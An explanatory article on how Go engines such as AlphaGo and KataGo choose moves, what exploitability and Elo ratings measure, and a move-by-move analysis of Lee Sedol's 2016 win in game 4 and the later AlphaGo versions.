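# Human wins against Go programs, from AlphaGo to KataGo, and what they show about the limits of AI

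## How Go engines choose moves, and what it means to be better than humans

Go is a two-player board game that originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. Engines, the programs that play it, could not beat a professional on even terms until October 2015. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an engine from the London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1, and later engines have become much stronger than any human in ordinary play. But since 2022 researchers, and then human players, have beaten top engines with the cyclic attack, a strategy that makes an engine build a ring-shaped group of stones and overlook the threat of its capture. In July 2026 the professional Shin Jin-seo, given a head start of two stones, won a match against the engine KataGo. How much these wins prove depends on how an engine chooses its moves and on what "better than humans" means.

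### The rules

The board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black and White take turns placing one stone on an empty intersection, and Black goes first. Stones do not move once placed. A player may pass instead, and two passes in a row end the game.

Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in a corner. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty, and then takes all its stones off the board. Even a group of forty stones can be captured in one move if it has only one liberty left.

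A group lives if the opponent can never capture it. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but cannot, because a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead. Players generally leave dead stones on the board until the game ends, then remove them.

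When two neighbouring groups each lack two eyes, sometimes each can survive only by capturing the other. In the simplest case, the number of liberties and whose turn it is decide which group wins. If both groups have four liberties, the side to move wins. If one has five and the other four, the group with five wins whoever moves first. A player who miscounts by one liberty can lose the whole group.

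The ko rule prevents endless repetition. In some shapes, after Black captures one stone, White could immediately capture the stone Black just played, which would restore the previous position. The rule forbids this, so White must first play elsewhere, ideally making a threat that Black has to answer, and may then recapture.

Under Chinese rules, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White also receives komi, typically 7.5 points, as compensation for moving second; the half point rules out ties. Engines mostly train under the Tromp–Taylor rules, a stricter version for computers, because human scoring requires the players to agree on which stones are dead. The Tromp–Taylor rules treat every stone left on the board as alive, so a player who passes before capturing the dead stones can lose the area around them.

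A weaker player may take Black and place handicap stones before White's first move. K handicap stones amount to K − 1 free moves if White keeps the komi, or K − ½ if White gives it up, as is standard in handicap games.

### How AlphaGo picks a move

In principle, a computer could solve Go by trying every sequence of moves to the end. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, or roughly 10^360 sequences. AlphaGo therefore looks at few moves per position and stops searching long before the end of the game. One neural network, the policy network, selects the moves to look at, and another, the value network, judges the positions where the search stops.

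The policy network receives the board as a stack of 19 × 19 grids, which record the colour of the stones, how many liberties their groups have and some other facts. It gives every legal move a probability, called the move's prior. DeepMind trained it to imitate people, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server. On positions held back from training, its first choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. The network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from a small patch of neighbouring points, and information from the far ends of a large group comes together only after several layers.

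DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by reinforcement learning, training it on results instead of examples. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, the training procedure made moves that had led to wins more likely and moves that had led to losses less likely. After one day and 1.28 million games, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

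The value network takes a position and returns one number, an estimate of who will win. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so the network memorised the games, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. They then generated some 30 million games with the improved policy network playing both sides and trained on one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. The value network therefore predicts who wins when AlphaGo's own policy plays both colours, as a stand-in for the unknown result under perfect play.

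AlphaGo also judged positions by random playout. A much smaller move-picker played the position out to the end, and AlphaGo recorded the winner. This move-picker matched human moves only 24.2% of the time, but it needed 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds. AlphaGo averaged the playout result and the value network's estimate with equal weight. In DeepMind's internal tournament, this version won at least 95% of its games against versions that used other combinations.

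Monte Carlo tree search puts the parts together. The search builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are possible moves, and it grows the tree by repeating four steps:

1. Selection: start at the root and follow the most promising branch at each position, until the path leaves the part of the tree already built.
2. Expansion: add the new position and store the policy network's priors for its moves.
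3. Evaluation: estimate who is winning there.
4. Backup: carry the estimate back up the path and update the average of every move on it.

Each pass of the search adds one visit to every move along its path, and the number of visits per turn is the usual measure of how much an engine searches. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the most visited move from the current position, because a few extreme evaluations distort a visit count less than they distort an average.

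### The selection rule

"Most promising" has an exact meaning. At each position the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average of all evaluations the search has collected beneath the move, from the viewpoint of the player to move, where +1 is a certain win and −1 a certain loss. P is the move's prior. N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position, and n is the number of visits to this move. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. It was 5 in the 2016 AlphaGo and 1.1 in the first published KataGo.

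The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves to which the policy network assigns a high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

Suppose a position has three candidate moves, the search has made 100 visits, and c is 1.1. With invented numbers, the sums look like this:

| Move | Prior P | Visits n | Average Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
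|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | +0.10 | 0.093 | 0.193 |
| B | 0.35 | 25 | +0.05 | 0.148 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.05 | 5 | −0.10 | 0.092 | −0.008 |

The search goes down move B because B has the higher total, even though A has the better average. It follows the same rule at each later position until it reaches a new one. Say the evaluation there is −0.21, a poor result. B's average falls from 0.05 to 0.04, its visits rise to 26, and its total drops to 0.183. A's total is still 0.193, so the next pass goes down A.

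Suppose there is a fourth move, D, with a prior of 0.001, meaning the policy network predicts that almost nobody would play it. If an unvisited move starts with a Q of 0, D's total after 100 visits is 0.011, too low for the search to try it. Provided A's average stays near +0.10, D will not get its first visit until the search has made roughly ten thousand. KataGo starts unvisited moves lower, up to 0.2 below the average of the position they come from, so D would wait even longer. D might still be the best move on the board. The search would find that out with unlimited visits, because this kind of search eventually converges on perfect play, but a real engine has to move after thousands or millions of visits.

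AlphaGo played better with priors from the original imitation network than with priors from the stronger, self-trained copy. Silver and colleagues suggest this may be because people choose among a range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

### Learning from self-play alone

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. AlphaGo Zero also merged the policy and value networks into one network with two outputs and dropped the random playouts. The open-source engine KataGo, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), kept this basic design but also trained the network to predict the final score and the final owner of every point. With these and other changes, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of DeepMind's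 method, using about a fiftieth of the computation.

Both engines learn by self-play. The network starts with random weights and plays games against itself, using tree search to choose every move. For each position, the training program stores how the search divided its visits among the moves and which side won the game. It then adjusts the network to bring its priors closer to the visit shares and its value estimate closer to the result. The search usually picks better moves than the raw priors do, so training on its visit shares tends to improve the network. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the process repeats.

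In each round of training, AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations a move. A new network replaced the current one in generating these games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it. This test measured the new network's strength against a closely related one. To keep the games varied, the program mixed random noise into the prior move probabilities at the root of the search, with a weight of one quarter, and chose each game's first 30 moves at random in proportion to their search visits. Apart from this randomness, nothing pushed the games towards positions the engine would avoid.

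The finished network can play without search by choosing the move with the highest prior. With search, it gets stronger as the number of visits increases. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) compares KataGo's best network of the time, playing without search, to a top-100 European player in one place and to top professionals in another. It estimates that with 4,096 visits per move, the network is much stronger than the best humans.

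### Average-case and worst-case performance

"Stronger than the best humans" in that sentence describes average-case performance, as "superhuman" normally does. Average-case performance is an engine's results against ordinary opponents who are trying to play good Go. Worst-case performance is its result against the opponent best suited to beat it, even if that opponent would do badly against anyone else.

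Game theorists measure the worst case by exploitability. Fix a player's strategy π, look for the counter-strategy σ that does best against it, and compare its payoff with what perfect play would give:

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v*

Here u(σ, π) is the average payoff of σ against π, and v* is the payoff σ's side would get if both sides played perfectly. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the definition in this form for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

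In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, then v* is 0 and perfect play means choosing each option a third of the time. The best counter to a player who always chooses rock is paper, which wins every round, so that player's exploitability is 1. If a player chooses rock half the time and the other options a quarter each, paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25. A player who mixes equally has an exploitability of 0. But on average that player wins only as often as they lose, even against someone who always chooses rock, so a player can be unexploitable without being good at beating weak opponents.

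A program's results against one strong opponent can greatly understate how exploitable it is. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained a program to play Leduc poker, a toy version of poker. A near-optimal program won 0.72 points a game from it, while a counter-strategy trained against it won 2.23 points a game, averaged over the two seats. Leduc poker is small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, and by that measure their program was about as exploitable as one that acts at random.

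Nobody can calculate exactly how exploitable a Go engine is, because Go has about 10^170 decision points. Researchers can instead train an opponent against a fixed engine and measure how often the opponent wins. That win rate is a lower bound on the engine's exploitability, since a better opponent might win more often.

Exploitability is also a blunt measure. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program that loses to one line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Chess and Go have no dice or hidden cards, so if a program always answers the same position with the same move, an opponent who has found one winning line can repeat it every time. Any imperfect engine may have such a line, so we learn little from knowing that one exists. Timbers and colleagues propose looking at how much training it takes to find it.

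### Non-transitivity and Elo ratings

A single ranking of players makes sense if strength is transitive, meaning that when A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but scissors beats paper. Each player in such a cycle may have only a small advantage over the next. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) considers three players who start by choosing all three options equally often, then increasingly favour rock, paper and scissors respectively. If each chooses a favourite 60% of the time and the other two options 20% each, the paper player beats the rock player in 44% of rounds, loses 28% and ties the rest. The scissors player has the same record against the paper player, as does the rock player against the scissors player. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) places real games on a spectrum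 between fully transitive and fully cyclic.

Elo ratings, the standard measure of strength in both chess and Go, sit at the transitive end by construction. Each player gets one number R, and only the difference between two numbers matters:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Under the Elo formula, players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 200-point lead raises that chance to about 76%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%, or odds of ten to one. Some papers, including *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), print the formula with e instead of 10 as the base, which would make the chance at 400 points only 73%. The 2016 AlphaGo paper also prints it with e, but its statement that a 230-point lead corresponds to a 79% chance of winning is correct only with base 10.

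Ratings come from fitting the formula to a set of results. For AlphaGo, DeepMind ran a tournament among engines and set the scale by fixing the rating of Fan Hui, the European champion, at 2,908 points. It also included his ten games against AlphaGo from October 2015. He lost all five formal games and won two of the five faster, informal ones. AlphaGo rated 2,890 on one machine and 3,140 on many machines. Under the formula, that gap gives the larger version an 81% chance of winning, and it won 77% of their games. The policy network alone, without search, rated 1,517.

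These ratings describe average performance against the players in the pool, and Timbers and colleagues warn that a different pool can even change the order of the ranking. The three rock-paper-scissors players in the circle do equally well overall, so they get the same rating and the formula predicts 50% for every pairing. In fact, one player in each pairing scores 58% on average, counting ties as half a win.

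## The 2016 match: move 37, move 78 and AlphaGo's one loss

Before March 2016, AlphaGo had played formal games against only one professional, the European champion Fan Hui, who was ranked 2 dan on a professional scale that runs up to 9. Fan lost 5–0 at DeepMind's London headquarters in October 2015, the first game by 2.5 points and the other four by resignation. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016, when it published the AlphaGo paper. Silver and colleagues wrote there that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away.

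Few people thought AlphaGo could beat the best players. Lee Sedol, a 9 dan with 18 international titles, said the October version played at the top amateur level and that he could give it one or two handicap stones. He predicted he would win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst. Jonathan Schaeffer, a Canadian AI researcher, compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who lacks experience and also expected Lee to win. Hajin Lee, the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave the two sides equal chances.

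These forecasts were based on the October games, and DeepMind had spent the next five months improving AlphaGo's two networks and its search. In DeepMind's own tests, the March version won more than half its games against the October version even after giving it three to four handicap stones. DeepMind cautioned that its ratings for the new version came from AlphaGo playing against itself, so they were an uncertain guide to results against people. Still, Lee may have judged the October version fairly but badly misjudged the March version.

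The two sides played in Seoul for a prize of $1 million. According to Google's running account of the match, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), they played without a handicap, under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5. Each side had two hours a game and then three 60-second overtime periods. All five games ended in resignation.

| Game | Date | AlphaGo's colour | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
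| 1 | 9 March | White | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | Black | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | White | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | Black | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | White | AlphaGo | 280 |

### The first three games

Lee changed his approach from game to game. Early in game 1 he played an odd move that David Ormerod, a commentator for the website Go Game Guru, took for a test of AlphaGo's opening play. AlphaGo answered it well and, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016), fought much more aggressively than it had against Fan. At move 102 it placed a stone inside Lee's area on the right side. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying, and he resigned after move 186.

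In game 2 Lee played safe instead, according to the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk. The commentators kept changing their minds about who was winning. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning rose steadily through the second half, and Lee was more than ten points behind when he resigned. He said afterwards that he had never felt he was leading.

Lee attacked all-out in game 3. He built a framework, a loosely outlined area that a player hopes to turn into territory, and AlphaGo invaded it at move 12. The invading group was weak, but Lee could not gain enough from chasing it. Late in the game he started a complicated ko fight, which had not come up in the first two games. AlphaGo won that too, and even played a large move elsewhere during the fight. Michael Redmond, a 9 dan professional who commentated in English, thought that no human professional could have beaten Lee that day. Lee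 had now lost the match, but the terms required all five games to be played.

### Move 37

The most famous move of the match came early in game 2. Go players label the columns A to T from left to right, skipping I, and number the rows from 1 to 19. Lee had just placed a white stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right edge. AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally next to it at P10, on the fifth line.

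Players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone down towards the edge. The opponent usually gains territory along the edge, and the attacker gains a wall of stones facing the centre. This trade is common against a stone on the third line, and AlphaGo made it in game 4 when it played Q10 against Lee's stone at R11. Against a stone on the fourth line, the trade looks bad because each stone the opponent adds along that line has three points behind it instead of two. This is why most professionals would not have considered the move.

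Redmond called move 37 "creative" and "unique", and Lee took an unusually long time to answer it. It is less clear whether the move won the game. The British Go Association's report names it as the apparent turning point. An Younggil, an 8 dan professional who also wrote for Go Game Guru, admired the move but called Lee's reply "exquisite", and he thought that control of the game changed hands several times afterwards. The move is famous because it was so unlikely. According to a text on Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would select it.

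That number estimates how likely a human player was to choose the move, because the published AlphaGo took its priors from the network trained on human games. By all accounts the estimate was correct. But AlphaGo plays its most visited move, whatever the prior, so the question is how a move with such a low prior collected the most visits.

### How the search treats an improbable move

A toy example shows how much a low prior matters. The figures are invented except for c, the weight of the bonus in the selection rule, which is 5, as in the 2016 paper.

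Suppose the search has visited a position 10,000 times. Move A has a prior of 0.5 and has received 5,000 of the visits. Move B has a prior of 0.0001 and has received none. The bonus, c · P · √N / (1 + n), comes to

A: c · 0.5 · 100 / 5,001 ≈ 0.01c

B: c · 0.0001 · 100 / 1 = 0.01c

The two bonuses are almost equal, even though the search has examined A thousands of times and has never examined B. With c at 5, each bonus is 0.05. If A's evaluations average +0.10 and an unvisited move starts at 0, then A's total is 0.15 and B's is 0.05, so the search still doesn't examine B.

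Now let the search run on, with A keeping its average and half of the visits. B's bonus grows with the square root of the total, and B gets its first visit after about 58,000. Everything then depends on what the evaluation returns:

- If it returns +0.20, B's total is about 0.26 against 0.12 for A. The search goes straight back to B and keeps going back for as long as B's average holds up.
- If it returns 0, B has to wait until about 200,000 visits for a second try. If every later evaluation also returns 0, B will have had four visits out of the first million.

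So a low prior delays a move but does not exclude it, as long as the first evaluation is good. The search is much more likely to miss a move that looks bad at first and proves strong only with the right follow-up several moves later, because four visits are not enough to find that follow-up.

Move 37 fits the favourable case. The British Go Association quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions a second, and reports that the program took more than a minute over each move in game 1. That makes at least 600,000 evaluations per move. A later DeepMind presentation put the speed at 60,000 a second, but even at the lower speed a search would reach the toy example's 58,000 visits in about six seconds. The value network, unlike the priors, was trained on self-play games, so it could give a high value to a position that human players would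 never have reached.

Move 37 needed a higher average value than its rivals to overcome its low prior, but the lead may have been smaller than Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, which says the average must have been very high. If a rival with a prior of 0.5 has received 100,000 of 600,000 visits, its bonus has shrunk to 0.019. The improbable move, with most of the other visits, has almost no bonus, so its average needs to be only 0.019 better, which is about one percentage point in the chance of winning. A low prior mainly makes it hard for a move to get its first few visits. After that, the search depends almost entirely on the evaluations.

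All of this applies to the current position on the board, which every pass of the search goes through. A position five or six moves later gets only a small share of the visits, perhaps 10,000 and often far fewer, so the search may never try an improbable move there.

### Game 4, step by step

Lee played White in game 4, and the first 11 moves repeated those of game 2. He then took territory in the corners and along the edges and let AlphaGo build a large framework across the top and centre. Go players call this strategy amashi. The player takes solid territory early, then invades the opponent's framework at the last moment and tries to keep the invading stones alive. Chris Garlock, managing editor of the American Go E-Journal, reported that Redmond thought Lee had been trying it since game 2 and that it had not worked until game 4.

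Ormerod thought Lee wanted an all-or-nothing game. AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin. One of its developers explained that it would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1.5 points over an 80% chance of winning by 20. That makes it very good at protecting a small lead through a long series of small exchanges. There is much less room for such exchanges if the whole game depends on whether one large area in the centre holds.

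For a long time the plan seemed to be failing. Lee invaded at the top with moves 40 to 48, but AlphaGo gave up four stones elsewhere and took the initiative. Lee probed the framework again with moves 72 to 76, but AlphaGo made no error in response. By then commentators had begun to think his position was lost.

**Move 78.** Lee placed a stone at L11, one step diagonally from the centre of the board. The move was a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones, in this case those at K11 and M11, and it had only two liberties. Gu Li, a Chinese 9 dan who was commentating, called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it at all. Hassabis told BBC radio that AlphaGo had given a very small probability to Lee playing there, and Goethe-Institut's *Machine learning* gives the figure as one in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

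AlphaGo answered with move 79 at K10, which Hassabis later identified as the mistake. The article *Human outsmarts AI* reproduces his Twitter messages from that day, in which he wrote that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79. That is +0.4 on the search's scale from −1 to +1, a healthy lead.

Between moves 80 and 86, Lee extended his attack to M10 and followed with another strong move at K12. AlphaGo's replies at moves 83 and 85 were reasonable, but its position was already damaged.

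**Move 87.** The value network's estimate dived. AlphaGo had made three more moves since its mistake before the number registered that anything was wrong.

AlphaGo then played a run of very poor moves from move 87 to move 101. It captured the stone at L11 with move 91, but the stone had already served its purpose, and Ormerod judged that Lee was ahead after White's reply at 92. An considered Black's move 105 the final losing move, which suggests that AlphaGo still had some chance of winning during this run.

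AlphaGo played better between moves 131 and 141, but not well enough to catch up. Near the end it made several strange moves that lost more points. Lee, who was in overtime, answered accurately. DeepMind had set AlphaGo to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%, and it resigned after move 180.

AlphaGo lost a winning position at move 79, and it played badly once its estimate of its chances of winning had fallen. These two failures need separate explanations.

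### Why move 79 went wrong

Ormerod suspected a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search, which neglects lines that look unpromising. Sometimes one of those lines matters, and the danger is then "off the search radar", as he put it. This fits what Hassabis said about the tiny probability of move 78. AlphaGo does not strictly delete any line, but as the toy example shows, giving a line four visits in a million has almost the same effect as deleting it.

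On its own, though, this explains only why AlphaGo allowed the wedge. When AlphaGo chose move 79, the white stone was already on the board, so the search started from that position and the prior of move 78 no longer mattered. If neglect also caused the poor reply, the search must have neglected a later move, either Black's correct answer or one of White's strong follow-ups to K10.

The 70% figure suggests a second fault. Hassabis specified that this was the output of the value network, and that output was wrong for about eight moves. If the value network had scored the positions just after K10 as bad for AlphaGo, even a shallow search would have steered away from them. It seems that the policy network did not lead the search to the right lines, and the value network's output did not show that they were needed.

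DeepMind's explanation on the day was more general. The Korean technology site beSUCCESS quotes David Silver, the lead researcher, as saying that AlphaGo learns from self-play, so it is hard to predict where there will be "holes in its knowledge", and that a strong player might be able to push it into one. Silver added that such weaknesses are hard to find "from internal evaluations alone", and DeepMind's tests mostly matched AlphaGo against other versions of itself. His account is compatible with Ormerod's view, but it also points to a problem in training. If AlphaGo's networks rarely produced moves like the wedge, that would have kept the move out of the search and also left few such positions in the games that the value network learned from, making its estimates there less reliable.

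Aja Huang, the DeepMind engineer who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board in Seoul, discussed the loss at a conference in the Netherlands three months later. Leiden University's *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016) confirms that he lectured there on 29 June. According to accounts that circulated afterwards, he blamed the policy network's guidance after move 78.

Huang had written about this kind of problem before AlphaGo. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, his paper with Müller, lists the handling of several simultaneous fights among the well-known weaknesses of Go programs. In the "two safe groups" problem, a player has two groups that are both safe against correct play, but random playouts contain blunders and each group survives in only 80% of them. If the two are independent, both survive in just 64%, so the errors compound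 and the program detects a danger that does not exist. The published AlphaGo took half of every evaluation from playouts, and Lee's wedge further complicated a crowded centre. This kind of error could plausibly have contributed to move 79, but that is only a guess.

Straight after the game, Lee named two weaknesses in AlphaGo, according to the German broadcaster DW. He said it had more difficulty when playing Black and responded badly to unexpected moves. The evidence for the first is thin, because AlphaGo had Black in only two games of the match and won one of them. The second is too broad, because Lee had also played unusual moves in game 1 and gained nothing from them. An unexpected move also had to lead to positions that the networks misjudged and that the search could not sort out in time.

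Lee later became more modest about his win. When he retired in November 2019, he told the Yonhap news agency that he had won because of a bug in AlphaGo's response to a tricky move.

### Why AlphaGo then played so badly

AlphaGo's moves from 87 onwards looked more like the play of a weak amateur than a misjudged fight. Ormerod recognised them as typical mistakes of programs that use Monte Carlo methods. Anders Kierulf, the developer of the Go program SmartGo, gives the most specific explanation in *Wishful Thinking*, though he was reasoning from AlphaGo's published design, without access to the program.

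He points to moves 87 and 161. Both are threats that the opponent can easily refute, and both either lose points or use up later opportunities. AlphaGo's search can find the refutation, but it also spends some of its visits on replies that ignore the threat, and it averages the results of all the replies.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose AlphaGo is losing, and a quiet move gives it a 12% chance of winning. A threat gives it 10% if the opponent answers and 90% if the opponent does not. Any competent opponent answers, so the threat is really worth 10%. But if 5% of the visits go to replies that ignore it, the average is

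0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%

and the threat looks better than the quiet move.

The same arithmetic does little harm when AlphaGo is ahead. Suppose the quiet move gives a 70% chance of winning, and the threat gives 68% if the opponent answers and 95% if not. The threat then averages just over 69%, so the quiet move is still rated higher. An opponent's blunder adds little when AlphaGo is already winning but can turn a lost game around, so unlikely blunders affect the average far more when AlphaGo is behind. This would explain why the poor moves began when the estimate fell.

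Kierulf discusses two remedies. One is to back up results by minimax, which assumes that the opponent picks the best reply, instead of averaging over replies. In the example, minimax gives the threat its true value of 10%. The other remedy, which SmartGo uses, is to adjust the komi inside the program until it appears to have a good chance of winning, so that it keeps playing sensible moves until the opponent makes a real mistake. Kierulf doubted that this would work well for AlphaGo because, as he understood it, the value network had learned to predict only who would win, not by how many points.

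His explanation does not account for move 79, when AlphaGo's estimate was still high. The averaging problem also shrinks as the search gets longer, because a growing share of the visits goes to the opponent's best reply under the selection rule. AlphaGo searched hundreds of thousands of positions per move, so the share of visits spent on bad replies may have been well below the 5% in the example. A smaller share would still be enough to change AlphaGo's choice if the alternatives were nearly equal, as they often are when every move loses.

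### Does a correct reply refute move 78?

The repaired AlphaGo probably does answer move 78 correctly. In *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a post on the Go forum Life in 19x19, wineandgolover reported that Huang had told his audience in Leiden that DeepMind had solved the problem, and that AlphaGo now found the correct response in the same position. The poster had not attended and was passing on what others had said. Even if the report is accurate, it covers only the one position that DeepMind had most reason to fix, and doesn't show how the repaired version would have handled a different move of the same kind.

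KataGo, an engine developed independently of DeepMind, provides better evidence. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), an online review of the game that uses KataGo, finds that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead as Black after move 78. An engine's estimate is not proof, and AlphaGo's own 70% estimate shows that one can be very wrong. But two programs, one of them independent of DeepMind, reportedly rated Black as still winning when Lee played the wedge. On that evidence, AlphaGo lost its lead with move 79, and the wedge did not force that loss.

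Some people conclude that the "divine move" was a trick, but the forum poster Solomon considered this in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* and took it back as disrespectful to Lee. A player who sets a trap chooses an inferior move in the hope that the opponent will not see through it. Solomon argued that everyone agreed the wedge was at least the best move available, and that it also happened to be the most complicated one. That seems right, but if White was already losing, every white move loses against perfect play, so "best" can only mean hardest to answer. By that standard Lee chose extremely well, because he found a problem that AlphaGo could not solve in the time it had, and did so with his own two hours nearly gone.

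### The early mistake in game 5

Lee asked to play Black in game 5. He had won with White, and he said a win with Black would be worth much more. His request also gave AlphaGo White, which he considered its stronger colour.

AlphaGo again went wrong early, between moves 48 and 58, when it played out a sequence in the bottom right corner that gained nothing and used up ko threats and other possibilities it might have needed later. Redmond wondered whether it had overlooked the "tombstone squeeze", a standard technique in which a player sacrifices stones to take away the opponent's liberties. Human players learn to recognise the pattern at sight, but a program that has not learned it must work through a long sequence in which nearly every move has to be exact. A search that spreads its visits over many moves is poorly suited to finding such a sequence.

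DW's *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* quotes Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo seemed to have made "quite a big mistake". Redmond said that move 48 resembled the error in game 4 but lost only about five points. The small loss may be why AlphaGo survived the mistake. It had more than 220 moves left, across the whole board, to win the points back, whereas in game 4 a single misjudged fight had decided the entire centre.

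By move 90 AlphaGo had caught up. The two sides then fought over the centre and the left side without either getting clearly ahead, and AlphaGo played the endgame almost perfectly. When only moves worth half a point remained, Lee was about 2.5 points behind, and he resigned.

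## Stronger engines and their known weaknesses, 2016–2022

DeepMind immediately started looking for the cause of the game 4 loss. According to IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025), David Silver cancelled the team's plans for the next day, including a sightseeing tour, so they could look for bugs. At the press conference after the game, which The Korea Times (2017) transcribed, DeepMind welcomed the loss as the kind of test it had come to Seoul for and promised to analyse the game at home and "improve and fix it".

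The team already knew about this kind of failure. Silver has said that in about one game in five, AlphaGo developed what they called a delusion, in which it misjudged a position for tens of moves. For that reason he had predicted a 4–1 win before the match.

Aja Huang reportedly announced in June 2016 that AlphaGo now answered move 78 correctly. But in a public question session after the release of AlphaGo Zero, Silver said the team had never guided AlphaGo to address specific weaknesses. They had worked on the learning method and relied on it to correct the errors. Silver's reasoning, quoted in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, was that when an engine rates a position as winning and then loses, training corrects the estimate, so more rounds of self-play should remove more delusions.

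In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver says DeepMind's team collected 100 positions that produced delusions. AlphaZero, a successor that learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, judged all 100 correctly without extra training aimed at them. When the team restarted training from new random weights, the same delusions disappeared in roughly the same order.

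This is good evidence that self-play removed the delusions DeepMind knew about, but weak evidence about any others, since the team could only collect errors it had noticed. Self-play also corrects an error only if the engine's own games reach positions where the error occurs. Silver said that perfect play is out of reach, "so there will always be weaknesses".

In the session where Silver said this, Thomas Anthony, who had developed a very similar training method, gave a reason to think the remaining errors would be hard to reach. To leave familiar positions, an opponent usually has to play moves that the search can already answer well, so the engine should have a lead too big to lose by the time the game reaches unfamiliar ones. The argument fails if an engine can lose even a huge lead through a single capture, as later happened with the cyclic attack.

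### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

On 29 December 2016 an unknown player called Magister began beating professionals on the Go server Tygem. It soon changed its name to Master and moved to another server, FoxGo. On 4 January DeepMind confirmed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. It had won all 60 of its games, playing about ten a day. Its opponents included Shin Jin-seo and the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, who lost to it three times. Gu Li, who also lost, offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to the first person to beat it.

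AlphaGo had clearly become more reliable. If Master had still lost one game in five, its chance of winning 60 in a row would have been about one in 650,000, but with one loss in twenty it would have been nearly 5%. The conditions also suited the engine. All but one of the games were played at 20 or 30 seconds a move in overtime, and the professionals had only a week to look for weaknesses.

Ke Jie got more time in May 2017, when he played AlphaGo Master in the Chinese town of Wuzhen with three hours a side. He lost 3–0. He lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but AlphaGo was not designed to maximize its margin, so the score doesn't show that he came close to winning. An hour into the second game, Demis Hassabis reported that Ke was playing perfectly by AlphaGo's evaluation, but Ke resigned after move 155. At the same event, five leading Chinese professionals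 played AlphaGo as a team, consulting each other on every move, and also lost. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition.

Master needed about a tenth of the computing power of the version that played Lee. Julian Schrittwieser, who answered questions alongside Silver, attributed this mainly to a better network that combined policy and value.

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games. After three days of training it beat the Lee version 100–0, and after 40 days it beat Master 89–11. DeepMind rated the Lee version at 3,739 Elo points, Master at 4,858 and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. Under the Elo formula, the Lee version would win about one game in 630 against Master.

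These gaps may not carry over to games against people, so adding them to the 4–1 result doesn't show that a human would need thousands of games to win one. Silver warned against a similar inference about handicap stones. Each major version up to Master could give its predecessor three stones and still win, but he did not think this carried over to people. Self-play makes AlphaGo especially good at beating weaker versions of itself. DeepMind had also not trained the networks for handicap games, and AlphaGo had never played one against a human. AlphaGo was far ahead of people in even games, but nobody had measured how many stones that lead was worth.

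### Why the contest seemed over

Lee's win in game 4 remained AlphaGo's only loss in 74 official games. The best human players had lost to it in fast and slow games, alone and as a team, and newer versions were beating the version that had beaten Lee, so most observers considered the contest between humans and Go programs settled.

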